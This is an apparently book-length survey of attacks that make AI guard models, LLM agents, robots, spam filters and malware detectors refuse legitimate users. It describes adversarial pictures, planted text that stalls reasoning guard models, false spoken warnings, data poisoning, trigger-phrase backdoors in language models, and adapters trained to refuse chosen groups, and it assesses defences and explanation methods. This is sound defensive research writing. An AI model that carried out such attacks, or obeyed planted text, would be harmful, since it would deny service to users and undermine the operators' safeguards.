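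In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for changes to pictures that would make an AI service refuse legitimate requests. They imagined an attacker who posts slightly altered pictures of everyday scenes online and waits for people to use them in requests. This attacker doesn't need access to a victim's device, but can't know what the victim will ask. Across four guard models that screen pictures together with text, the altered pictures caused refusals for 76% to 86% of realistic requests. The alterations changed each colour value by at most about 6% of its range. On one guard model, halving that limit reduced the attack's success rate only from 83% to 78%.

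The attacker could also choose which violation the guard models flagged. In tests that targeted a particular label, such as violent crime or sexual content, the models applied it in 77% to 81% of cases. A false label could harm a user more than a refused request if the service suspends accounts for repeated violations.

However, the attack needed the guard model's parameters, and pictures made for one guard model worked on the others less than 4% of the time. A service whose guard model is private would therefore be much harder to attack this way. The attacker also has little control over who picks up the pictures.

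#### Guard models that never finish

Some guard models write an analysis before reaching a verdict. They often protect AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as browsing websites or editing files. The agent has to wait for the verdict before each action.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, planted text in material that agents read, which made the guard models write much longer analyses. They developed the text on one open model, and it also worked on eight others, including models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The analyses became 13 to 63 times as long. In tests with complete agent systems, the worst delays were 18 to 148 times the normal wait.

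An attacker can deny users service by making the guard model write a very long analysis, even if the model never makes a wrong decision. A time limit doesn't fully solve this. If the system blocks the action when time runs out, the attacker has still shut out a legitimate user, and if it allows the action, a harmful one can get through unchecked. More capable guard models sometimes wrote even longer analyses, so this weakness may not disappear as models improve.

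Access is also easier to gain here than in the attack on templates, because an attacker only needs to put text on a web page or in a file that an agent will read. One such document can delay other agents that share the same guard model.

### False alerts to robots

A robot that takes spoken commands should stop when someone shouts a warning. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested whether false warnings could stop such a robot from doing its job. They used a simulated household robot controlled by one of four models: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5 or Qwen3-VL. At each step, the model received a picture of the room, its task and a transcript of nearby speech. They inserted short, ordinary safety phrases into the transcript. The attack required no knowledge of the model.

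With the five most effective phrases and no defence, the models stopped the robot in 45% to 84% of trials. In a related test, three different warnings worked better than one, stopping it in 79% to 98% of trials, but repeating the same warning didn't reliably help. The models seem to have treated different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. That is usually sensible, but the models couldn't tell from a transcript that every warning came from the same loudspeaker.

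The researchers then tried to defend the robot by changing its written instructions. Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable reduced the average rate of false stops from 68% to 12%, but it also reduced every model's response rate for genuine hazards to below 7%. No instruction they tested reliably suppressed false alerts while preserving the response to real ones.

Counting only complete stops can also make a defence look better than it is. Under the same instruction, Qwen3-VL rarely stopped, but it repeatedly acknowledged the warnings instead of continuing its task. Steinberg and Gal count some form of disruption in 98% of its trials. The defence itself caused much of this, since about two-thirds of trials were disrupted even without a false alert.

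The trade-off is not surprising, since a false warning and a real one can use the same words, and the model needs other evidence to tell them apart. Across all the settings, warnings about a spilled liquid, which the robot could check against its picture of the room, stopped it in 2.4% of trials, compared with 10.9% for warnings about an overheating motor, which it could not check. A robot with access to the motor's temperature might do better, but the researchers did not test one. They also used no physical robots, so the results cover only the models' decisions.

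### When a simpler attack would do

These results come from researchers' own tests, and none of the studies documents an attack on real users. Ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which disrupt a service by other means such as overwhelming it with traffic, were already abundant when Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010. An attacker who could do the same harm more easily would have little reason to study a model's weights:

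| Attack | What the attacker must control | Simpler way to do similar harm |
|---|---|---|
| Altered attributes in access control | The victim's staff record | Remove the victim's permissions |
| Text in a chatbot template | A file on the victim's device, or a template the victim installs | Break the chatbot program |
| Altered pictures | A copy of the guard model, and pictures that users choose to upload | Overload the service |
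| Text that delays an agent | A page or file that the agent reads | Overload the service |
| False alerts to a robot | A loudspeaker near the robot, or its transcription service | Unplug the robot or block its path |

Steinberg and Gal concede that an attacker could simply unplug the robot. They describe a more worrying scenario in which an attacker takes over an online transcription service used by many robots, but that attacker could also turn the service off.

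The subtler attacks have the advantage of being hard to recognise. A broken program obviously needs repair, but a refusal that cites a safety policy suggests that the user did something wrong. The user of a black-box system can't tell an attack from an ordinary false positive, and may have no way to prove that the request was harmless. The planted pictures and web pages can also reach strangers whose devices the attacker could never access, so these two attacks seem the most likely to be worth the effort.

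Attacks on security software are also difficult because changing one instruction in a program may break it, whereas an attacker can adjust any pixel slightly and still have a valid picture (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, 2021). High success rates on pictures therefore don't carry over to malware detectors. Someone who wanted antivirus software to block a rival's product would also have to get the altered version to the rival's customers, and anyone who could do that could put real malware in it instead.

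An attacker may also cause wrongful refusals as a first step toward getting something harmful through later. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack that makes a detector raise so many false alarms that human moderators stop trusting it. The company might then abandon the detector.

### Defences

The most direct defence is to check where an input came from before the model sees it. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying a speaker's voice before the speech becomes text. In their tests, telling the models to obey only registered voices still left an average of 58% false stops, because a transcript contains no voice to check. False alerts worked least often when the operator's commands arrived as text through a separate channel. Averaged over all phrases and instructions, they then stopped the robot in 2% to 4% of trials, compared with 5% to 14% when the commands were also spoken.

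Checking the source would help elsewhere too. A chatbot provider could verify that a user's template has not changed, and Zhang and colleagues advise anyone who sees a surge of refusals to inspect the whole path a request takes. A network operator who blocks computers for apparent intrusions needs to know that the traffic came from those computers. Altered pictures are harder to deal with, because the user chose to upload them.

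Cleaning up suspicious inputs has worked less well. Shi and colleagues tried compressing and blurring their altered pictures, but at least 61% of the attacks still succeeded. Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences against inserted text. Both lowered the attack's success rate. But with either defence, the guard models caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack. Barreno and colleagues had warned that making a model more robust against the worst case generally makes it less effective on average.

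Operators can also limit what happens automatically when an input is flagged. A service might hold the request for review, ask the user for another form of proof or impose a block that soon expires. SpamBayes, an email filter, has an "unsure" category for messages it can't confidently classify. A service that handles pictures could refuse one only if a second, unrelated guard model also flags it, since Shi and colleagues' attacks rarely worked on more than one model. But an attacker might learn to fool both, and an unsafe picture would get through whenever the second model missed it. Such limits make most sense where letting a bad case through does little damage, so they suit a photo-editing service better than an agent that can delete a company's files.

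Secrecy gives some protection, which is a fair argument for keeping parts of a model private. Barreno and colleagues recommend limiting what attackers can learn about the training data and the model. On Llama Guard 3, attackers who could see only the replies blocked 85% of requests, compared with 99% for those who had the model's weights. When the inserted text went in a random place, the rates fell to 51% and 84%. But secrecy did not stop the attack, and it would also make the weakness harder for independent researchers to find.

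Developers of safeguards usually focus on harmful requests that get through, but they also need to measure how many legitimate requests the system refuses while someone is trying to cause refusals. Ordinary traffic alone is a poor test, because false positives in security systems tend to come from legitimate work that looks like an attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) adds labelled examples of such work to its test data, including nightly backups and engineers responding to an emergency, so that developers can trace each false alarm to its cause.

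Tests that include only attacks can also mislead. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) re-examines a detector for tampering with an AI agent's stored memory. The detector's original false positive rate came from sessions with tampered memories but no data leak. In ordinary sessions, it flagged every one in which the agent looked up a stored fact before sending a message. Several of the models tested routinely did this, so the detector would have treated their normal behaviour as an attack.

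## Training data altered so that a system learns to refuse legitimate users

Spam, malware and network attacks change constantly, so operators keep retraining their security models on new examples, many of them from outsiders. Anyone can email a company whose spam filter trains on incoming mail, or upload a file to the services where developers collect malware. Data poisoning means altering a model's training data so that it learns a wrong rule. An attacker can do this to such systems without breaking into anything.

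An attacker who poisons a model also doesn't have to tamper with what the victim submits, because the model will refuse the victim's ordinary messages.

### How a spam filter can learn to block a supplier

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned the training data of SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*). The study is dated, and by 2018 Gmail was combining several models with a reputation system (Bursztein, *Attacks against machine learning*, 2018). But SpamBayes is simple enough that anyone can check by hand how the attack works.

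SpamBayes trains on emails that carry a label, spam or legitimate, and gives each word *w* a score:

P(*w*) = N_H·N_S(*w*) / (N_H·N_S(*w*) + N_S·N_H(*w*))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data (spam researchers call legitimate email "ham"). N_S(*w*) and N_H(*w*) are the numbers of those emails that contain the word *w*. A word scores 1 if it appears only in spam and 0 if it appears only in legitimate email.

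For each new message, the filter takes up to 150 words with scores far from 0.5 and combines them into an overall score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message spam if the overall score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or below, and "unsure" if it is in between.

Suppose a company has trained the filter on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails. A supplier's name appears in 2 of the spam emails and 20 of the legitimate ones, so it scores 0.09 and helps the supplier's messages get through. A rival of the supplier then sends the company 101 spam emails containing the name. The company labels them as spam and retrains the filter. The name's new score is

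5,000 × 103 / (5,000 × 103 + 5,101 × 20) = 0.83.

The name now counts as evidence of spam. A common word in the same emails changes much less:

| Word in the hostile emails | Spam emails containing it | Legitimate emails containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | 2, then 103 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Common word | 50, then 151 | 500 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

These figures ignore a step called smoothing, which pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value. The names of suppliers, products and staff are easy targets because they are rare in most mailboxes. A few hostile emails can therefore outweigh all the legitimate ones that mention them.

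The company labeled the 101 emails correctly, because they really are spam. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write only the body of an email and that the victim would always label it as spam. Retraining only on emails the filter gets wrong might not help, since an attacker may be able to write emails that the current filter gets wrong.

### Blocking a whole mailbox, or one message

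To disrupt a whole mailbox, an attacker can send spam that contains as many ordinary words as possible. Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public collection of emails based on the energy company Enron's archive. They trained a spam filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Each hostile email contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When 101 of these emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Emails that used words from an English dictionary did less damage because the dictionary lacks the slang and misspellings that people use.

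The attack was larger than the figure of 1% suggests, because the hostile emails were long. At 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. A length limit would stop emails like these, though the researchers thought attackers could adapt to it.

A user who loses this much mail will probably turn the filter off, which lets the attacker's advertisements in. The targeted attack instead aims to block specific messages. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. He sends the customer spam containing words he expects in the bid, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees.

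They tested this on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, with a mailbox of 5,000 messages and 300 hostile emails. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the expected email changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. With 100 hostile emails and half of the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Partial guesses work because the attack raises the scores of the guessed words a lot and barely lowers the others. In the invented example, a rare word missing from the hostile emails would fall only from 0.091 to 0.089.

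The filter labeled some of the targeted messages "unsure" instead of spam. Some email programs move unsure messages into a separate folder, where the customer may never see them, while others leave them in the inbox.

### Screening the training data

The researchers' main defence tests each new email before the filter learns from it. It trains the filter on 20 emails from the existing pool, once with the new email added and once without, and compares the two versions on 50 other emails. It repeats this five times with fresh samples and rejects the new email if it makes the filter much worse on average.

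In a small trial, this defence rejected every email from the mailbox-wide attacks and none of 120 ordinary spam emails. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate test messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. The researchers called the experiment preliminary, and the gap might shrink in a larger trial.

The defence could not distinguish the targeted emails from ordinary spam. It measures harm to mail that the company already has, but a targeted attack harms a message that hasn't arrived yet. In the invented example, only 20 of the 5,000 legitimate emails mention the supplier. If half of the 50 test emails are legitimate, the chance that any of them mentions the supplier is only about one in ten. Even if one did, one changed word would rarely change the verdict.

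A second defence left the hostile emails in the training data and adjusted the filter's thresholds to suit the new scores. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all real spam as unsure, even when hostile emails made up only 1% of the mailbox. Users would therefore have lost most of the benefit of having a filter.

Later researchers looked for ways to screen training data with less computation. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that the 2008 defence has to retrain the model for every item it checks and can be unreliable when the dataset is small. Their method trains a model on all the data, uses it to classify the same data, and removes items whose labels the model considers very improbable. It then retrains the model and repeats the process. It needs no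 trusted data and no estimate of how many items are hostile, but most of the data must be sound.

Müller and colleagues tested their method on seven small datasets with up to 10% of the training data poisoned. On one of these, a spam dataset, the stronger of two attacks reduced a neural network's accuracy from 88% to 79%. They report that their method made at most half as many errors as earlier defences in spotting poisoned items. However, it looks for items with the wrong label. The emails about the supplier have the right label, so a method of this kind could easily leave them in.

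### A readable filter was still vulnerable

The attack worked on SpamBayes even though the filter was not a black box. Its operators could list every word with its score and recalculate any score from four counts. Attackers could also use the published formula to work out which words to send.

The filter's readable word scores made the damage easier to find. Nelson and colleagues plotted the score of every word in three target emails before and after an attack, and the words the attacker had guessed stood out. An operator who had kept last week's scores could sort the words by how much their scores had changed and see the supplier's name near the top. With a neural network, the operator could still discover that good mail was going missing, but would have no comparable list to search.

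Such a list doesn't show why a score changed. A supplier's name might also score higher because criminals had started sending fake invoices in its name, which would partly justify the increase. Someone would have to read the emails that raised the score to decide whether that had happened.

Other filters used the same learning method, including the Thunderbird email program's filter, the machine-learning part of SpamAssassin, and BogoFilter. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a textbook chapter on the SpamBayes attacks, notes that the attacks' effect on these filters would depend on how each uses the learned score in its final decision. SpamAssassin, for instance, combines the score with other checks, so a poisoned score alone might not block a message.

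### Allergy attacks on worm filters

The SpamBayes study had a precedent in network security. Some defences against new worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) learn patterns, called signatures, from suspicious traffic and block any traffic that matches them. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed that an attacker could mount what they called an allergy attack, using such a system to cut off the network it was supposed to protect.

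One of their targets was a system called Autograph. As Nelson and colleagues describe the attack, the attacker first behaves badly enough for Autograph to mark his computer as suspicious. He then sends traffic that resembles the network's legitimate traffic. Autograph derives a signature from that traffic and blocks everyone whose traffic matches.

Chung and Mok (2007) argue that comparing each new signature with a stored sample of normal traffic, and rejecting any that would block it, is not enough when normal traffic has certain common characteristics. They devised two attacks that this check can't stop. The check resembles the 2008 defence for spam filters, and both can protect only the kinds of legitimate traffic or mail that are in the sample.

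### False labels for harmless apps

Developers of malware detectors often depend on outsiders for both the files in their training data and the labels. A service called VirusTotal runs each uploaded file through dozens of antivirus programs and stores a copy. Developers commonly label a file as malware if enough of those programs flag it.

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could corrupt the training data of Android malware detectors through a method called label spoofing. The attacker adds a small file to a harmless app. The file does nothing inside the app, but antivirus programs recognise it from real malware and flag the whole app. A detector that trains on the flagged app learns to associate the app's harmless code with malware. The detectors in the study ignored the part of the app that held the added file, so they could not learn that the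 file had triggered the flag.

The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Antivirus programs flagged all of them, with an average of 13 out of 62 programs flagging each one. As a check, the researchers also uploaded 20,284 apps that they had repackaged without the extra file, and no program flagged any of these. They then had the 160 altered apps deleted so that nobody would train on them.

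They simulated the rest of the attack on their own computers, using about 33,000 training apps, half of them malware. The table shows how often three detectors wrongly flagged legitimate apps, with each detector's threshold set to catch 95% of malware:

| Share of training apps with false labels | Linear model | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
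| 5% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 13.9% |

A real attacker would struggle to do serious damage this way. Poisoning even 1% of the training data means altering 328 apps, and this raised the false positive rates by less than one percentage point. Boosted trees, the kind of model that Rotterdam used, were affected much less than the other two models.

Making a detector block one particular app took far fewer added samples. The researchers added five variants of TikTok labeled as malware, which made up 0.015% of the training data. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of legitimate apps, the linear model and the boosted trees then flagged the real TikTok app in every run, and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. The share of malware that the detectors caught hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at overall performance would not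 have noticed the attack.

The attack's success depended heavily on the threshold. When the researchers set it to wrongly flag only 0.1% of legitimate apps, the linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 false variants, while the boosted trees needed 100 variants to flag it 80% of the time. But at this stricter threshold the linear model caught less than two-thirds of malware, compared with over 90% at the looser one.

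Planting five variants may also be harder than it sounds, because an attacker can upload them to VirusTotal but can't make a detector's developer include them in a training set. The altered copies also lose the original app developer's digital signature, so an antivirus company could exempt the genuine app by keeping a list of trusted signatures. That would protect TikTok better than a new app from a small developer who isn't on the list.

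Lan and colleagues also tried a defence that compares each training app's label with those of the most similar apps. It did not reliably stop the targeted attack because the false variants resembled one another and all had the same label, so each made the others look correct. At the looser threshold, the boosted trees still flagged TikTok in every run. The defence also did harm when there was no attack. At the strict threshold, one of the other detectors caught 59% of malware without the defence and 35% or less with it. The researchers suggest that detectors should analyse more of each app, which would at least bring the added file into the analysis.

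### Language models that refuse particular groups

A poisoned language model can refuse people because of who they are or what they ask about. The tampering with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o described earlier was meant to cause refusals in general. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) instead trained models to refuse questions about chosen subjects and groups while answering almost everything else.

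Developers often customise a language model with an adapter, a small add-on that takes much less computing power to train than the model itself, and many share their adapters online. The researchers considered an attacker who trains an adapter to refuse harmless questions about one group and uploads it for others to use. They tested this with men, the US Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers as targets. With 1,200 poisoned examples among 10,000, four models refused about 88% to 91% of questions about the targets on average, but only about 2% of questions on unrelated subjects. When 2% of the examples were poisoned, one model still refused 68% of questions about the targets.

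The refusals carried over into programs that used the models. With 1% of its training data poisoned, a medical chatbot became 23 percentage points less likely to answer patients from one ethnic group. In a test of CV screening, a model that refused to summarise CVs from one university's graduates produced a 27-point gap in selection between them and other applicants. A rejected applicant would have no reason to suspect that the model had never summarised her CV.

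These attacks are hard to detect because many safeguards check for harmful output, and a polite refusal contains none. The attack also evaded a more advanced method that checks for signs of tampering inside the model. But the low percentages of poisoned data don't show that the attack would be easy. An attacker who trains the adapter controls all of its training data, so poisoning only 1% makes the attack harder to notice but no easier to carry out. The difficult part is persuading a developer to use the adapter. The main tests also used models that were small and old by the standards of 2026.

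Al Mamun and colleagues also tested federated learning, in which several participants train copies of a model on their own data and send the changes to a central server. One malicious participant was enough to cause the refusals, without having to persuade anyone to download anything, and existing checks on participants' contributions did not catch the attack.

#### A fixed number of documents

Large language models learn first from a huge amount of text, mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples across the model sizes they tested. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The study's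 team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

Researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data of language models of several sizes to teach them to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

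The SpamBayes formula has a similar property. If the company's mailbox were ten times as big but the supplier's name still appeared in only 2 spam and 20 legitimate emails, 101 hostile emails, about 0.1% of the messages, would raise the name's score to 0.84. The rest of the mail has little effect because almost none of it contains the name. A language model learns very differently, so this is only an analogy, but a rare trigger phrase also appears in little ordinary text that could offset the planted documents.

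The models in this study did not refuse legitimate users, and they behaved normally without the trigger. If the trigger were a company's name, the same method might make a model useless for questions about that company, but Souly and colleagues did not test this. If the name appears often on the web, the attack could need many more documents, as it does with the common word in the spam example. In related experiments, the researchers found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour. Such hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, is hard for auditors to find because they are unlikely to try the right phrase by chance.

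### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-documented real case comes from the antivirus industry. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, had detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared all ten files dangerous, according to a January 2010 Kaspersky presentation described by KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site. The head of Dr.Web, a rival company, told the site that his firm had run a similar test. It sent slightly altered harmless files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean, but a week later half of the antivirus products flagged them.

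Both companies wanted to expose rivals that copied other firms' verdicts. Their tests show that a false label can spread through real security products, which label spoofing depends on. A company can copy a verdict without using machine learning, so the tests don't show that a model had learned anything wrong.

A more serious accusation remains unproven. In 2015 Reuters reported claims by former employees that Kaspersky had secretly doctored files so that competitors' products would flag clean software. SecurityWeek reports that there were two sources, who said the activity peaked between 2009 and 2013. Kaspersky denied the accusation and said it had itself been a victim in November 2012, when somebody manipulated it into classifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming service Steam as malicious. Security executives told Reuters that the damage from such attacks is hard to assess because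 antivirus programs produce false positives for many other reasons.

Another incident on VirusTotal is closer to an attack on training data. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that researchers at the security company McAfee found many variants of one piece of ransomware that somebody had generated with an automatic rewriting tool. Some of the variants couldn't run but still received the same ransomware label. Such files could corrupt a detector's training data, but the record includes no case of a legitimate program being blocked as a result.

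Attackers also made at least four large attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, according to Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse. Groups of spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping to get their own messages through. He also saw people abuse reporting tools against legitimate users and businesses, for revenge or to harm a competitor. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the app stores' rankings. Bursztein gives no figures for how often such campaigns get legitimate content blocked.

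### Limiting what outsiders can teach a model

Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user or internet address can contribute to the training data. This would make the attack on the supplier's name harder, but an attacker can buy access to many accounts and addresses. He also advises running each new model alongside the old one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly handles a fixed set of known attacks and normal content. Either check should catch a change that misclassifies 36% of legitimate mail, but both would probably miss an attack on a single expected message unless the tests include something very similar.

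Operators can also avoid punishing people directly based on user reports. Bursztein suggests first checking whether the reports are genuine and combining them with other evidence. This matters most for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as closing an account.

When an operator expects a message, a simpler option is to accept all mail from the sender's verified address, regardless of its wording. A company waiting for bids could do this for each bidder. The supplier's bid would then arrive even if the rival had trained the filter to reject messages containing the supplier's name.

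## Why explanations added afterwards can mislead

Post-hoc explanations appeal to organisations that want to keep a complex model that performs well. Different explanation methods measure different things, and people easily mistake one kind for another.

### Four ways to explain an output

#### LIME

LIME imitates a model in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, including one whose code is secret. To explain why a benefits model gave a claim a high score, LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the claim and gets the model's score for each. It then fits a short weighted sum to those scores, giving more importance to copies that closely resemble the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

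Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*).

Here *f*(*z*) is the original model's score for an altered copy *z*, and π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the real claim. Ω(*g*) is a penalty that keeps *g* short enough to read. The explanation is the list of weights in *g*, such as "recent change of address: +0.3".

LIME's explanations depend on randomly altered copies of the input and on someone's choice of what counts as close to the original. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this makes the explanations uncertain, which the list of weights does not show.

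#### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's score among its inputs. In an invented example, a fraud model considers only whether a claimant has recently changed address and phone number:

| Details the model takes into account | Score |
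|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Change of address only | 20 |
| Change of phone number only | 30 |
| Both | 60 |

A claimant who has changed both their address and phone number scores 60, 50 points above the starting score. If the address is counted first, it adds 10 points and the phone number adds 40. If the phone number is counted first, it adds 20 points (30 − 10) and the address adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives the address 20 points and the phone number 30, which add up to the full 50.

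With *n* inputs, the value for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. A model like Rotterdam's, with 315 inputs, has far too many such sets to check one by one, so software has to estimate the values or exploit the structure of the model.

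The claimant could easily misread these values. If she is told that her phone number contributed 30 points, she might expect a score of 30 without the change, but the table shows that she would score 20. If the threshold were 25, correcting an error about her phone number would clear her, even though subtracting its Shapley value leaves a score of 30, which is above the threshold.

Leaving an input out is also a problem, because most models can't run with one missing. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, averages the model's output over plausible values of the missing inputs. To simplify the calculation, programs often assume that the inputs are independent. But if nearly everyone who moves house also changes phone number, the program will run the model on many hypothetical people who did only one of these things. As with underspecified models, the scores for such people may be close to arbitrary,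 but they still affect the explanation.

#### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that affect a model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*, which measures how much the score *S* for a label would change if a pixel *x* became slightly brighter. Other methods smooth the gradient, discard its negative values or combine it with the picture.

A saliency map highlights pixels but doesn't show what the model does with them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost identical on the same photograph of a dog. A researcher who published only the husky map would give the impression that the network had recognised the dog for sensible reasons.

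#### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result, such as "you would have been approved if your income had been £2,000 higher". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes finding the smallest such change by solving

min over *x*′ of λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *x* is the real case, *x*′ the altered one, *y*′ the desired output and *d* the distance between the two cases. The program raises λ until the altered case gets close enough to the desired output.

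The result depends heavily on how the program measures distance. The paper trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance test score. For one Black student with a below-average prediction, the explanation based on an unadjusted distance changed the student's race to white and the grade average to 5.3, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. A measure that allowed for the different ranges of the inputs left the grade average alone and raised the test score from 28 to 33.5, but it still changed the student's race to white.

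That counterfactual shows that the network's prediction depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't rule this out. The one for a white student with a below-average prediction changed only the test score, even though the network used race. Similarly, a rejected applicant whose letter mentions only income can't conclude that nothing else counted against her. To find bias, the paper recommends large-scale statistical analysis over individual explanations, and the journalists in Rotterdam did essentially that kind of analysis.

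### If an explanation were perfect

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model completely would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell which cases those are.

This argument holds for an explanation meant to replace the whole model, but a simplified explanation can still be useful if people know how large its errors are and where they occur. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that complete faithfulness is usually impossible and aim only to match the model near one case. LIME can also measure how well its simple model fits the altered copies of that case and show the user the result.

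Some errors are easy to find. Suppose a readable summary agrees with a fraud model on 9,000 of 10,000 claims. The agency can run both on every claim and withhold the summary for the 1,000 where they differ. It should also check who those 1,000 people are. If they were all among 2,000 claimants over 55, the summary would be wrong for half of the older claimants, despite agreeing with the model on 90% of all claims.

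Rudin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that two models can produce the same output for different reasons, and comparing their outputs will not reveal this. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simpler model to approximate COMPAS and, because race mattered in the simpler model, accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations.

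For that reason she would call most of these accounts "summaries of predictions". The new name would help because a summary can correctly show that a model gives one group higher scores without being presented as an account of how the model calculates them. Her argument applies less well to counterfactuals. If a program has run the altered case through the real model, the statement about that case is true, though it leaves out almost everything else the model does.

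### Maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map of a bird usually outlines the bird, which makes it look convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depended on what a network had learned. They replaced the network's fitted weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps at each stage until nothing the network had learned remained.

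Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps throughout. Maps from the plain gradient and ordinary GradCAM changed a great deal, as they should. Some other methods fell in between. Their numerical values changed, with positive and negative contributions scrambled, but a person could still make out the bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network.

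In another test, the researchers trained a network on pictures with randomly shuffled labels. It memorised the training pictures but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. They compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training, and found them very similar.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of these tests depend on the images used. When the images contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. So a single failure doesn't rule out a method for every use. But the original experiment shows that a map can look sensible even when the network has learned nothing, so a doctor shouldn't trust a diagnosis just because the map highlights the lungs.

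### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had seen methods disagree about the same output. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared six methods on several models. One was a neural network with only seven inputs, trained on the records of 4,937 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated each one high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the inputs tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on a model that classified news articles, where each word was an input. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation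 of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. But two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when the researchers compared them pixel by pixel.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. In the invented fraud example, the phone number has a Shapley value of 30, but removing it lowers the score by 40, and both figures are correct. But if either can be presented as "the reason" for the decision, an organisation could pick whichever method gives the most convenient answer. Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they resolved disagreements. In 86% of responses, the practitioner either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

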